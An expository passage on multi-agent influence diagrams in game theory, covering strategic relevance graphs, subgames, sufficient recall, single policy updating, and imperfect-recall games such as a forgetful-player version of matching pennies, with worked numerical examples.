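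Bob's decision can be solved first. If the tree is sick, he expects 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 from calling the doctor and 0.1 × 10 = 1 from not calling. If the tree is healthy, he expects 7 from calling and 10 from not calling. He therefore calls exactly when the tree is sick, and he can work this out without knowing anything about Alice's decisions.

If the tree dies with probability p, building the patio is worth 6p − 2(1 − p) = 8p − 2 to Alice, so she should build it when p is above 0.25. The table gives the value of building in each of her four contexts, under Bob's actual rule and two alternatives. A dash marks a context that cannot arise.

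| Bob's rule | Poisoned, doctor came | Poisoned, no doctor | Not poisoned, doctor came | Not poisoned, no doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls if the tree is sick | 1.2 | −2 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Always calls | 0.56 | – | −1.36 | – |
| Never calls | – | 3.76 | – | −0.56 |

Given Bob's actual rule, Alice should build exactly when the doctor has come. A visit means that the tree is sick, and although treatment makes it less likely to die, it still dies with probability 0.4. If no doctor has come, the tree is healthy, and building would lower her payoff by 2. If Bob instead never called a doctor, she should build after poisoning the tree.

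Alice can evaluate the poison only now. She expects 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.46 if she uses it and 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 if she does not, so she poisons the tree. If her patio rule had been never to build, poisoning would have lowered her utility by 0.5 with no benefit.

The three rules form a Nash equilibrium. Finding it required computing 14 expected utilities: four for Bob, eight for the patio and two for the poison. Bob has 4 pure rules, and Alice has 16 for the patio and 2 for the poison, so an exhaustive search would have had to consider 4 × 16 × 2 = 128 combinations.

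### The mechanised graph

Besides the other decision rules, an agent may need to know some of the game's probabilities and payoffs. Hammond and colleagues (2023) show both kinds of dependence in the mechanised graph, which keeps the original graph and adds a parent to every node. Each decision gets a decision-rule node Π, and each chance or utility node gets a parameter node Θ, which stands for its table of probabilities or payoffs. Each decision-rule node also has an arrow from every added node that is relevant to it. The test for an arrow from a parameter node is the same as before, with that node in place of the other decision's rule.

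The tree game has nine nodes, so its mechanised graph has eighteen. These arrows run into the three decision-rule nodes:

| Decision rule | Relevant decision rules | Relevant parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Π_Doctor | none | Θ_Dead, Θ_Shade, Θ_Fee |
| Π_Patio | Π_Doctor | Θ_Sick, Θ_Dead, Θ_View |
| Π_Poison | Π_Doctor, Π_Patio | Θ_Sick, Θ_Dead, Θ_View, Θ_Effort |

Bob does not need to know how often trees fall sick, because he sees whether his own tree is sick. Alice needs to know Bob's decision rule but not his payoffs, so the doctor's fee affects her decision only by changing what Bob does, along the path Θ_Fee → Π_Doctor → Π_Patio.

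A game's original graph never has a cycle, but the added nodes can form one. In the hiring game from the first section, the worker wants to know whether the firm rewards a degree. The firm cannot observe temperament, so it wants to know which workers get a degree. Each decision rule depends on the other, so neither can be worked out first.

### Subgames

Bob's decision can be solved separately because everything it relies on lies within a small part of the graph. Hammond and colleagues (2021) use this idea to define a MAID subgame, which is built on a set of nodes that meets two conditions. The set must contain every node on any directed path between two of its nodes. For each decision in the set, it must also contain every node whose rule or parameters are relevant to that decision. The subgame has one version for each combination of values that the outside nodes with arrows into the set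 can take.

Several subgames can contain the same decisions, and a solver needs only the smallest of these. In the tree game, that leaves two proper subgames to solve, one inside the other. The smaller consists of Doctor, Dead, Shade and Fee, with one version for a sick tree and one for a healthy tree. The larger adds Sick, Patio and View, with one version for a poisoned tree and one for an unpoisoned tree. Solving the smaller subgame, then the larger, then the whole game again gives the order Doctor, Patio, Poison.

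The corresponding game tree has no proper subgame. In a game tree, a subgame is a branch with everything that follows from it, and it must not split an information set. Bob's information set for a sick tree contains one node where Alice used poison and one where she did not, so a cut after Poison or after Sick would split it. After Doctor, each of Alice's information sets contains one node with a sick tree and one with a healthy tree, so a cut there would split them too. Hammond and colleagues note that a MAID can have more subgames than the equivalent game tree, and this game is an example. Fox (2024) states in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* that, in the best case, finding a Nash equilibrium is exponentially faster with MAID subgames than with a game tree.

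Subgames can also be used to exclude non-credible threats. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of policies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every version of every subgame. In an example from the 2021 paper, two taxis park in turn outside an expensive hotel or a cheap one. If the second taxi's policy is to park at the expensive hotel whatever the first does, the first should park at the cheap one. But if the first taxi did park at the expensive hotel, the second would earn 3 at the cheap hotel and only 2 by joining it. Carrying out the threat is therefore not optimal in that subgame, and only one of the game's three equilibria in pure policies is subgame perfect.

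### Solving a large game piece by piece

When the relevance graph has cycles, optimising the decision rules one at a time is impossible, but optimising them in groups may still be possible. A strongly connected component is a set of decision rules in which arrows lead from each rule to every other, directly or through other rules in the set. A rule that is not on a cycle forms its own component. Treating each component as a single node removes all the cycles, so the components can always be put in order.

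Koller and Milch's algorithm starts by assigning every decision an arbitrary rule that gives every action positive probability. It then takes a component that relies on no other, converts that part of the game into a small game tree, and finds an equilibrium with ordinary game-solving software. The solved decisions become chance nodes with fixed probabilities, and the algorithm moves on to a component that relies only on those already solved. The arbitrary rules elsewhere do not invalidate the solution, because Koller and Milch prove that if several rules are individually irrelevant to a decision, they are also irrelevant when changed together.

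Their proof that the result is a Nash equilibrium assumes perfect recall. Without an assumption like this, an agent might gain by changing two of its rules together even if it could not gain by changing any single rule. With perfect recall, an agent's later decision never relies on its earlier ones. If the agent changes several rules together, it loses nothing by undoing the change at the latest decision, because the original rule there was optimal and remains so whatever the agent does earlier. Repeating this step restores the original policy without a loss, so the joint change cannot have been an improvement. The next section covers sufficient recall, a weaker condition on an agent's memory.

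The landowners' game from the first section, which Koller and Milch call the Road example, shows how much work the method can save. Plots lie in pairs on opposite sides of a road that is being built from north to south. Each owner has private information about his land, sees what stands in the row just to the north, and cares about the buildings to the north, to the south and across the road. His rule relies on the rules of the southern neighbour, who builds later, and the owner opposite, whose building he cannot see. It does not rely on the northern neighbour's rule, because he already sees that building and knowing the rule behind it would add nothing relevant to his payoff. The rules of owners opposite each other therefore rely on each other, so each pair forms a component. The algorithm solves the southernmost pair first and works north.

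Koller and Milch give each private fact and each building three possible values. With only four plots, the game tree has 3^8 = 6,561 endpoints. The first two owners have 3^3 pure policies each. The last two have 3^27 each, because each of them observes three things with three possible values. A standard solver that lists every combination of pure policies would need a table with 3^60 entries, or about 4.2 × 10^28. Koller and Milch print 4.7 × 10^27, about a ninth of what their formula gives. Their algorithm solved a road with 34 plots, whose game tree has 3^68 endpoints, in about an hour and 21 minutes. The running time grew polynomially with the number of plots.

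The Road game suits the method because each component contains only two decisions, however long the road is. If every owner cared about every other plot and saw none of them, all the rules would fall into one component and the method would save nothing. This problem is common when several learning agents act simultaneously and each one's payoff depends on what the others do, a situation for which *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also draws relevance graphs. Koller and Milch left open whether a solver could also exploit structure inside a component.

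### What an arrow proves

Koller and Milch prove that s-reachability is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the test finds no connection, the rule at D′ is irrelevant to D whatever probabilities and payoffs the game has. Completeness means that if the test finds a connection, the rule is relevant for at least one choice of probabilities and payoffs on the same graph, though not necessarily for those in the game at hand.

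Suppose that Alice gained 1, instead of losing 2, by building next to a living tree. She would then build in every context, whatever Bob's rule was. The test would still indicate that the patio rule relies on Bob's, because it uses only the graph, which doesn't change with the size of the payoffs. No test that uses only the graph can do better, since any arrow it left out would be needed for some other set of payoffs. The superfluous arrows may make components larger than necessary, but a solver that follows them will never leave out a rule it needs.

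### Contexts that never arise

The test also assumes that an agent wants a good action in every context, as in subgame perfect play, including contexts that its own or other agents' rules prevent. Hammond and colleagues (2023) contrast this with plain best responses, which need not be good in contexts of probability zero. With plain best responses, which rules are best also depends on which contexts can arise, so a rule at D′ can become relevant just by affecting what the agent observes at D. Their test for plain best responses adds this second kind of relevance.

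In the tree game, Alice's poisoning rule is relevant to her patio rule for plain best responses, though not for subgame perfect play. Suppose that if she poisoned the tree, she builds the patio only when the doctor has come, and if she did not, she builds it regardless. This patio rule is a best response as long as she does poison the tree, because the second half never applies. If her poisoning rule changes to "do not poison", the same patio rule earns her 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.36, when a different one would earn her 0.24.

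By the same test, the poisoning rule is relevant to Bob's, because it affects whether he sees a sick tree. This has no effect with the numbers above, since a tree can fall sick without poison and Bob may see a sick or a healthy tree whatever Alice does. But the relevance graph for plain best responses must allow for all numbers, so it gains the arrows Poison → Patio and Poison → Doctor. All three rules are then in one component, so there is no longer an order for solving them one at a time.

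Contexts of probability zero also cause a problem for the definition of strategic relevance. Suppose that trees never fell sick without poison. If Alice never poisons the tree, "never call a doctor" is an optimal rule for Bob, but it stops being optimal if she starts. As Koller and Milch's 2001 definition is worded, Bob's rule would then rely on Alice's, which contradicts their graphical test. Hammond and colleagues use a later version of the definition, with an extra condition for contexts of probability zero. The condition is meant to exclude cases like this one, in which Bob could have chosen a rule that was optimal both before and after the change, namely to call a doctor if the tree is sick. The shorter wording is still used, for example in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), which applies strategic reliance to models with a single decision maker.

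## A shop robot that sees only its current stock, and sufficient recall

In the tree game, Alice and Bob had perfect recall, and we could find their rules one at a time because the relevance graph had no cycle. We can sometimes do the same for an agent that has forgotten part of its past, if what it has forgotten would not have changed its later choice.

Suppose a robot runs a small shop. It first decides whether to order goods, which costs 2. Stock is then high with probability 0.9 if it ordered and 0.2 if it did not. Later the robot sees the stock level and either runs a promotion or holds back. It keeps no record of its orders, so by then it doesn't know whether it placed one. Its income from sales is:

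| | High stock | Low stock |
|---|---|---|
| Promote | 10 | −2 |
| Hold | 4 | 2 |

The graph has two decisions (Order and Promote), one chance node (Stock) and two utility nodes (Cost and Sales). Order points to Stock and Cost, while Stock and Promote point to Sales. The only observation edge runs from Stock to Promote. Perfect recall would require another from Order to Promote.

### Solving backwards without a full memory

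The order rule is relevant to the promotion rule if Π_Order is d-connected to Sales, given Promote and Stock. The path Π_Order → Order → Stock → Sales is blocked because the robot knows its stock, and the path from Stock through Promote is blocked for the same reason. Cost also depends on the order, but it is excluded from the test because it is not downstream of Promote. The order rule is therefore irrelevant to the promotion rule. The promotion rule is relevant to the order rule, because the path Π_Promote → Promote → Sales is open. The relevance graph therefore has a single arrow, from Promote to Order, and no cycle.

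The robot can therefore work out its promotion rule first. With high stock it should promote, for a payoff of 10 instead of 4, and with low stock it should hold, for 2 instead of −2. Under this rule, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 2 = 7.2 from ordering and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 from not ordering, so the robot orders.

A memory edge from Order to Promote would raise the number of contexts at the second decision from two to four. The robot would still do best to promote exactly when stock is high, and its expected utility would still be 7.2.

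Without that edge, some mixed policies have no behavioural equivalent, as with the striker who forgot his first shot. For example, the robot could toss a coin in the morning to choose between "order, then promote whatever the stock" and "don't order, then hold whatever the stock". It can't reproduce this policy by randomising each decision separately, but it loses nothing as a result. The plans yield 6.8 and 2.4 respectively, so the coin toss averages 4.6, well below 7.2.

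### Two shelves and a missing memory

Now give the robot another task. In the morning it puts half of a delivery on shelf A or shelf B. In the afternoon it does the same with the other half, without seeing or remembering where the first half went. It earns 2 if both halves are on A, 1 if both are on B, and 0 if they are apart. If it chooses A with probability p in the morning and q in the afternoon, its expected utility is

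2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For a given q, choosing A in the morning yields 2q and choosing B yields 1 − q, so A is better when q is above 1/3. The same holds for the afternoon with p in place of q. The best rule for each decision depends on the rule for the other, so the relevance graph has a cycle.

Suppose the robot starts with B both times and tries to improve one rule at a time. Changing either rule alone splits the delivery and lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, so the robot stops at 1, although changing both would give it 2. If it starts by choosing at random both times, its expected payoff is 0.75. Switching the morning rule to A raises this to 1, and then switching the afternoon rule to A raises it to 2.

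For a single robot, "B both times" is not a Nash equilibrium, because in a Nash equilibrium no agent can gain by changing any part of its policy, or all of it. If two robots with the same payoff each placed one half, "B both times" would be an equilibrium, since neither could gain by changing its own choice alone.

A memory edge between the two choices would leave the best payoff at 2 but remove the cycle. The best afternoon rule would be to use the same shelf as in the morning, whatever the morning rule was. The robot would then choose A in the morning.

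The shop robot would have the same difficulty if it could see neither its stock nor its past order. It would then have four pure policies:

| | Promote | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Don't order | 0.4 | 2.4 |

A robot that neither orders nor promotes has an expected payoff of 2.4. Ordering alone or promoting alone would lower that payoff, but doing both would raise it to 6.8. Adding the edge from Stock to Promote raises the best payoff from 6.8 to 7.2, so the edge's value of information is 0.4. Adding it also removes the cycle, which lets the robot find the best policy one rule at a time.

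### Sufficient recall

Milch and Koller introduced a condition, called sufficient recall, that separates the first shop robot from the other two cases. An agent has sufficient recall if the relevance graph, restricted to that agent's decision rules, has no cycle. A game has sufficient recall if all its agents do. Cycles that pass through another agent's rules are allowed, so any agent that decides only once has sufficient recall.

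Perfect recall implies sufficient recall, because an agent that remembers everything never needs its earlier rules to choose a later one. The shop robot shows that the converse is false. The definition assumes that each rule governs only one decision, so it does not cover absent-minded agents.

Every MAID with sufficient recall has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. The proof can build on the previous section's argument for perfect recall, in which an agent undoes a joint change one decision at a time.

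We first require every action to have at least some small probability ε in every context. Play can then reach every context that chance allows, so no rule can count as optimal merely because its bad parts never apply. We then assign each decision to a separate player, who receives the payoff of the agent whose decision it is. Each player's expected utility is linear in its own probabilities, so Nash's theorem gives a set of rules in which no single rule can be improved while the others stay fixed.

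It remains to show that no agent can gain by changing several of its rules together. An agent's own rules form no cycle, so they can be listed with each relying only on those before it. The agent can undo a joint change by restoring its original rules in this order. When it reaches a given rule, any of its own rules which that rule relies on have already been restored, so the original rule is still optimal and restoring it does not lower the agent's expected utility.

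Finally, as ε shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges, because the rules are lists of probabilities. Expected utility varies continuously with the probabilities, so the limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

Fox proves a stronger result, that a subgame perfect equilibrium exists, by solving the components of the relevance graph in turn. His proof assumes that each new component adds at most one decision per agent, which is not always true. In a card game with private hands and two rounds of betting, a player's two bets can belong to the same component because they are linked through the opponent's decision rule. The argument above does not need this assumption.

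### Sufficient information

A game has sufficient information if the relevance graph over all agents' rules has no cycle. This condition is stronger than sufficient recall. It guarantees an equilibrium in pure policies because each rule can be optimised alone once the rules it relies on are fixed, and a decision optimised alone always has a best action in each context. The agent can pick any action that ties for best.

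The tree game, for example, lacks perfect information, but its relevance graph has no cycle, and the three rules found for it were pure. Fox and colleagues give the taxi game as another example.

Matching pennies has sufficient recall but not sufficient information. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Each player decides once, so neither has a cycle among its own rules, but the two players' rules depend on each other. The game has no pure equilibrium, and in its only behavioural equilibrium both players choose heads with probability one half.

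A computer can check either condition quickly, because both depend only on the graph. Finding or recognising the equilibrium may take much longer. Fox and colleagues prove that checking whether given policies form an equilibrium is, in the worst case, as hard in games with sufficient information as in MAIDs generally. One reason is that even calculating an expected utility can be intractable in a large network.

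### Improving one rule at a time

The procedure that could stop at 1 with the two shelves is called single policy updating. Lauritzen and Nilsson's *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001) introduced it for a decision maker with limited memory, or for several who share one goal. It starts from any set of rules and replaces them one at a time, each with a rule that is best given the current versions of the others, until a full round brings no gain. If every replacement is a pure rule, the procedure must stop, because there are finitely many pure policies and expected utility never falls.

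Their main example is the pig breeder from the first section, who decides each month whether to treat a pig and knows only the latest test result. A pig is ill in the first month with probability 0.1. From one month to the next, a healthy pig falls ill with probability 0.2, or 0.1 if it is treated. An ill pig stays ill with probability 0.9, or 0.5 if it is treated. The test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and negative for 90% of healthy ones. Each treatment costs 100 Danish kroner, and the breeder has three chances to treat. In the fourth month, the pig sells for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is ill.

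Lauritzen and Nilsson start with a breeder who treats at random and update the rules from the last month to the first:

| Rule changed | New rule | Expected utility (kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| none | treat at random every month | 644 |
| month 3 | treat if the test is positive | 667 |
| month 2 | treat if the test is positive | 690 |
| month 1 | never treat | 727 |

A second round brings no improvement. The problem is small enough to compare all 64 pure policies, and none does better than 727. Treating after every positive test yields 718, never treating yields 669 and always treating yields 586.

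A breeder with full records could reach 729 kroner. He would leave the pig untreated in the first month and treat it in the second only if both tests so far were positive. In the third month he would treat it if the latest test was positive or if both earlier ones were. Complete memory is therefore worth 2 kroner per pig.

The breeder without records does not have sufficient recall. His earlier treatments affect how likely the pig is to be ill now, and therefore how he should interpret a positive test. The benefit of an early treatment depends in turn on what he will do later. Single policy updating was not guaranteed to find the best policy here, but it did.

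### Soluble diagrams

Lauritzen and Nilsson also identify a class of diagrams, called soluble, in which single policy updating is certain to succeed. A decision is extremal if, given that decision and everything observed at it, the utility nodes downstream are d-separated from all other decisions and from everything observed at those. An extremal decision has a rule that is best whatever rules the other decisions use. Fixing this rule turns the decision into a chance node, which may make another decision extremal. A diagram is soluble if repeating this step can turn all its decisions into chance nodes.

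In a soluble diagram, one round of updates in the right order finds the best policy if the initial rules give every action a positive probability. Otherwise, a rule could seem optimal even if it prescribes a bad action in a context that never arises. All diagrams with perfect recall are soluble.

As Lauritzen and Nilsson define it, solubility is slightly stricter than sufficient recall. Suppose a robot stocks two market stalls and checks the weather only at the stall it is stocking, while sales at each stall depend on the weather at both. The best stocking rule for one stall doesn't depend on the rule for the other, so the robot has sufficient recall. But neither decision is extremal, because the weather the robot sees at one stall carries information about sales at the other.

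Solving an enlarged, soluble diagram can also show how close a policy is to the best one in a diagram that is not soluble. Lauritzen and Nilsson enlarge the pig diagram by letting the breeder see, at each decision, the previous month's test result and treatment and whether the pig was really ill. The enlarged diagram is soluble, and its best policy yields 732 kroner. No breeder could know whether the pig was really ill, but extra information cannot lower the best achievable payoff, so no policy in the original diagram can yield more than 732. The breeder would therefore know, without comparing all 64 policies, that 727 was within 5 kroner of the best he could do.

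### Observations that an agent can ignore

Milch and Koller ask instead which observation edges can be deleted. They call a set of observations ignorable at a decision if, for any probabilities and payoffs in the game and any rules at the other decisions, some optimal rule ignores them. They prove that a set is ignorable exactly when it is d-separated from the agent's downstream utility nodes, given the decision and its remaining observations. If the shop robot had a memory edge from Order to Promote, the order would be ignorable, because Stock blocks its path to Sales.

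For a single decision maker, Lauritzen and Nilsson show that deleting ignorable edges one after another does not lower the best payoff. Every order of deletion ends with the same smallest diagram. Some diagrams become soluble only after these deletions.

With several agents, deleting edges one at a time can leave some unnecessary edges in place. In one of Milch and Koller's examples, a movie star wants to avoid a robot fan, and the robot wants to eat wherever he does. Each chooses between two restaurants after seeing which has the prettier sign, though neither cares about signs. Neither can ignore the sign as long as the other might use it. But if both observation edges are deleted, neither has a reason to look at the sign. Milch and Koller therefore start with no observation edges and add back only those that are not ignorable. They used this method to reduce the landowners' observations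 in the first section.

They prove that every Nash equilibrium of the resulting smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original, provided that the original has sufficient recall. A simple case shows why they need this condition. An agent sees a coin and writes "heads" or "tails" on a note. Later it has forgotten the coin, so it reads the note and guesses, earning 1 if it is right. With both observation edges it can always be right. With only one edge or neither, its expected payoff is 0.5, because it must both see the coin when it writes the note and read the note when it guesses. The procedure that starts from no edges would therefore add neither and stop at 0.5. The agent lacks sufficient recall because the best way to write the note depends on how it will read it, and vice versa.

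Milch and Koller's own illustration is less convincing, because the equilibrium they describe is not one by their own definition. Their star dines out twice, forgets where he went the first time and would like to choose the same restaurant again. He knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team, and the robot does not. Milch and Koller say that if the star didn't know the sponsor, the only equilibrium would be for both to choose at random each time. But the star would do better to go to one fixed restaurant on both nights, which he can do without knowing the sponsor.

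Deleting ignorable edges can also remove good equilibria, even when all agents have sufficient recall. Suppose the star now wants only the best food. The robot knows which restaurant has it and still wants only to eat with the star, who sees where the robot goes before he chooses. In the best equilibrium for both, the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows. The robot's knowledge of the food is ignorable, because if the star always follows, they will eat together at either restaurant. But if the edge is deleted, the star can no longer learn anything about the food from the robot's choice, and this equilibrium disappears. Milch and Koller left open how to define a test that preserves such equilibria.

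### When an added observation is worth something

We can also use ignorability to tell when a new observation edge cannot help a single decision maker. If the new observation is ignorable once the edge is added, its value of information is zero for all probabilities and payoffs. For soluble diagrams, Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt give a criterion for when an edge can help, which is complete in the sense of the previous section. If an edge remains after all ignorable edges have been deleted, some choice of probabilities and payoffs gives it a positive value.

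As with the arrows of a relevance graph, the edge may still be worthless with the numbers in a particular game. With the payoffs above, seeing its stock is worth 0.4 to the shop robot. If a promotion with low stock earned 3, seeing the stock would be worth nothing, because the robot would promote at either stock level.

### A cycle does not rule out an equilibrium

Sufficient recall guarantees a behavioural equilibrium, but it is not necessary for one. The robot with two shelves and the pig breeder both lack it but still have a best policy. A lone agent that is not absent-minded always has a best policy, because it never needs to randomise and has finitely many pure policies. With several agents, if there is a cycle among one agent's rules, the graph no longer guarantees a behavioural equilibrium, and whether one exists depends on the payoffs. The next section describes a game with no behavioural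 equilibrium.

Some cycles appear in the relevance graph even though the best rules don't depend on each other. The graph for the pig problem includes arrows from the earlier treatment rules to the last one, but Lauritzen and Nilsson found that treating after a positive test is the best rule for the third month whatever the earlier rules are. A cycle can also result from how the payoffs are drawn. If the shop robot's sales and ordering cost were combined in one utility node, that node would have an edge from Order. This would create an open path from the order rule to the payoff, and so a cycle in the relevance graph, although the game and its best policy would be unchanged.

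The exact optimum can sometimes be found even when there is a cycle. *Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Mauá and De Campos, 2011) presents an exact algorithm for a single decision maker that does not assume perfect recall. It outperformed a leading earlier method on randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and 10^64 policies.

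## A player who forgets his own earlier move

With an opponent, the kind of forgetting that affected the robot with two shelves can leave a game without any Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. Fox and colleagues show this with a version of matching pennies between Alice and a forgetful Bob.

### Forgetful Bob

Bob must submit a side of his coin some time before the game and confirm it on the day. By then he has forgotten which side he submitted. If his two choices differ, he forfeits and loses. If they agree, the game is ordinary matching pennies: Alice wins if her coin shows the same side as his, and Bob wins if it shows the other. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Bob's payoffs are therefore:

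| Bob's two choices | Alice plays heads | Alice plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | −1 | 1 |
| heads, tails | −1 | −1 |
| tails, heads | −1 | −1 |
| tails, tails | 1 | −1 |

In the graph, Alice's decision A and Bob's decisions B_1 and B_2 all have edges to both utility nodes. There are no observation edges, so neither player sees the other's choice, and Bob does not remember his choice at B_1 when he reaches B_2. His best choice at each decision depends on his decision rule at the other, so the two rules form a cycle in the relevance graph.

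### Why there is no behavioural equilibrium

Let p be the probability that Bob submits heads and q the probability that he confirms heads. He chooses heads twice with probability pq and tails twice with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Alice's choice matters only in these two cases, and playing heads instead of tails changes her expected payoff by

2pq − 2(1 − p)(1 − q) = 2(p + q − 1).

If p + q is greater than 1, Alice's only best response is heads. But Bob's only best response to heads is to choose tails twice, which makes p and q both 0 and contradicts the assumption. If p + q is less than 1, the same argument applies with heads and tails swapped.

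That leaves p + q = 1, which makes Alice indifferent. Bob is now as likely to choose heads twice as tails twice, so his wins and losses in those cases cancel on average. His expected payoff is minus the probability that he forfeits:

−[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = −[p² + (1 − p)²] ≤ −1/2.

He could do better with a pure policy. If Alice plays heads with probability s, "heads twice" gives him 1 − 2s and "tails twice" gives him 2s − 1. One of these is at least 0, so he gains at least 1/2 by switching to it. No value of p + q is compatible with an equilibrium.

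### What each player can guarantee

The same conclusion follows from comparing what the two players can secure. Suppose Alice knows Bob's probabilities but not his actual choices. She picks the side that gives him the smaller chance of winning, either pq or (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these chances is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. Bob therefore cannot guarantee himself more than 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2 with a behavioural policy. He gets exactly −1/2 by tossing a fair coin at each decision.

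If Bob knows Alice's probabilities instead, he can always get at least 0, as shown above. Alice can keep him from getting more than 0 by tossing a fair coin.

In an equilibrium, Alice's rule would minimize Bob's payoff given his policy, so he would get at most −1/2, the most he can guarantee himself. Bob's policy would also be the best response to Alice's rule, so he would get at least 0, the lowest payoff she can limit him to. No payoff satisfies both conditions, so Alice's rule and Bob's policy cannot form an equilibrium. In ordinary matching pennies, both limits are 0.

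Philipp Wichardt published a game tree of this kind in 2008. In Fox's adaptation, a player whose two choices differ loses 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin at each decision then guarantees only −1, no better than always choosing the same side, while the opponent can still only limit the player to 0. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, retell the game as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks a side before the whistle, picks again just before the kick without remembering the first choice, and succeeds only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way.

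### The missing middle

Proofs that an equilibrium exists usually rely on a fixed-point theorem, in this case Kakutani's. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that is among the best responses to itself, so it is a fixed point of the function that maps each set of policies to its best responses. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point under several conditions, including convexity, which requires any weighted average of two best responses to also be a best response.

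Bob's behavioural policies violate this condition. If Alice tosses a fair coin, Bob's best responses are (p, q) = (1, 1) and (0, 0), each with an expected payoff of 0. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which makes him forfeit half the time and lowers his expected payoff to −0.5.

As Alice's probability of heads rises past one half, Bob's best policy jumps from "heads twice" to "tails twice". Bob's best policy also jumps in ordinary matching pennies, but when Alice's probability is exactly one half, any probability of heads is a best response for Bob, and the equilibrium uses one of these intermediate policies. When Bob forgets his earlier move, the intermediate policies are worse than the two extremes.

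The cause is the product pq in Bob's expected payoff, which is linear in each probability separately but not in both together. If two separate players with Bob's payoffs made his two decisions, there would be an equilibrium in which all three players tossed fair coins. Neither of the two could gain by changing his own choice, since the other's coin toss would still cause a forfeit half the time. Tewolde and colleagues study this weaker kind of equilibrium, called a "multiselves" equilibrium. The same strategies are not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because Bob can gain by changing both of his rules at once.

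### One toss before play

A mixed policy solves Bob's problem. He tosses a fair coin once, before submitting anything, and uses the result to choose between "heads twice" and "tails twice". He never forfeits, and his expected payoff is 0 whatever Alice does. If Alice also tosses a fair coin, neither can gain by changing policy, so their policies form a Nash equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed policies for every MAID.

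Fox and colleagues represent a mixed policy by adding a correlation variable to the graph. For Bob, this is a new node C with no incoming edges and observation edges to B_1 and B_2. Its values are his four pure policies, and he follows the sampled policy at both later decisions. C is a decision node because Bob chooses its probabilities, and it has its own decision-rule node in the mechanised graph. B_1 and B_2 remain decision nodes because Bob also chooses how his choices there depend on C.

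C must not have an edge to A, because Alice could then see the result of Bob's toss, copy it and win every time.

A behavioural mixture is more general. The agent first draws a behavioural policy at random, then randomises again at each decision using that policy's probabilities. Suppose Bob's toss selects either (0.9, 0.9) or (0.1, 0.1), perhaps because he fails to carry out his plan one time in ten at each decision. He then forfeits with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. He chooses heads twice and tails twice with probability 0.41 each, so his expected payoff is −0.18 whatever Alice does. A behavioural mixture is an ordinary behavioural policy if the first draw has only one possible result, and a mixed policy if nothing is random after that draw. An agent that is not absent-minded gains nothing from this generality, because each behavioural policy in the mixture has an equivalent mixed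 policy by the half of Kuhn's theorem that still applies to such an agent.

Even mixed policies do not guarantee the stricter kinds of equilibrium. Fox shows this by adding two agents to Wichardt's game. We can think of the first as controlling a display that shows the forgetful player's first choice either correctly or reversed. This agent earns 1 if the display is correct. The second agent sees the display, but not whether it is reversed, and earns 1 for correctly guessing the player's second choice.

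In the mixed equilibrium, the forgetful player's two choices always agree, so the guesser should copy a correct display and contradict a reversed one. Subgame perfect play requires a good guess in both cases, but the guesser cannot tell which case holds, so no subgame perfect equilibrium exists. In the original graph, no open path connects the player's first choice to the second, so the display appears irrelevant to the guess. The correlation variable adds a fork that opens a path between the two choices.

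### Is the correlation variable a memory?

Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed policies out of their study because coordinating a player's choices in this way "would imply a form of memory". The objection is reasonable in Bob's case, because on the day of the game he must still know the result of his toss, which determined his first choice. The edge from C to B_2 therefore gives him exactly the information that the missing edge from B_1 would have given him.

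But the correlation variable can also represent a plan fixed beforehand. Suppose Bob is a program, and before each match its developer installs one of two versions at random, "always heads" or "always tails". The program stores nothing between its two decisions, yet they are always the same. A behavioural policy also has to persist from one decision to the next, since Bob must still follow the probability q when he plays. A mixed policy differs in that the plan changes from match to match, because Alice could learn a permanent plan and win.

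A mixed policy is therefore realistic only if something in the situation can preserve a fresh random draw until play ends. Fox and colleagues think it is often more natural to model a single agent as randomising when it reaches each decision.

Bob draws the correlation variable before play, so it cannot record anything he learns later. It helps an agent that forgets its own choices, but it cannot replace a forgotten observation.

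### Forgetting actions and forgetting observations

Mamoru Kaneko and Jude Kline had already separated these two cases for game trees in the 1990s. A player has A-loss recall if it loses information only by forgetting its own actions. This means that for any two nodes in the same information set, the player's records of what it saw and did on the way to each must either be identical or first differ in an action the player took. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) uses the term "signal loss" for cases where the records first differ in something the player observed.

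Forgetful Bob and both robots from the previous section have A-loss recall. The pig breeder, who forgets old test results, does not, and neither does the striker who remembers his first shot but not the wind.

An agent that follows a known pure policy loses nothing by forgetting its past actions. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) proves a precise version of this by comparing a game with its coarsest perfect recall refinement, which is the same game with just enough memory restored to give every player perfect recall. If the original game has A-loss recall, both games have the same pure plans, apart from instructions for situations that a plan itself rules out. Mixed policies can therefore achieve everything in the original game that they can in the refined one. However, forgetting does take away A-loss players' ability to get the same results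 by randomising at each decision.

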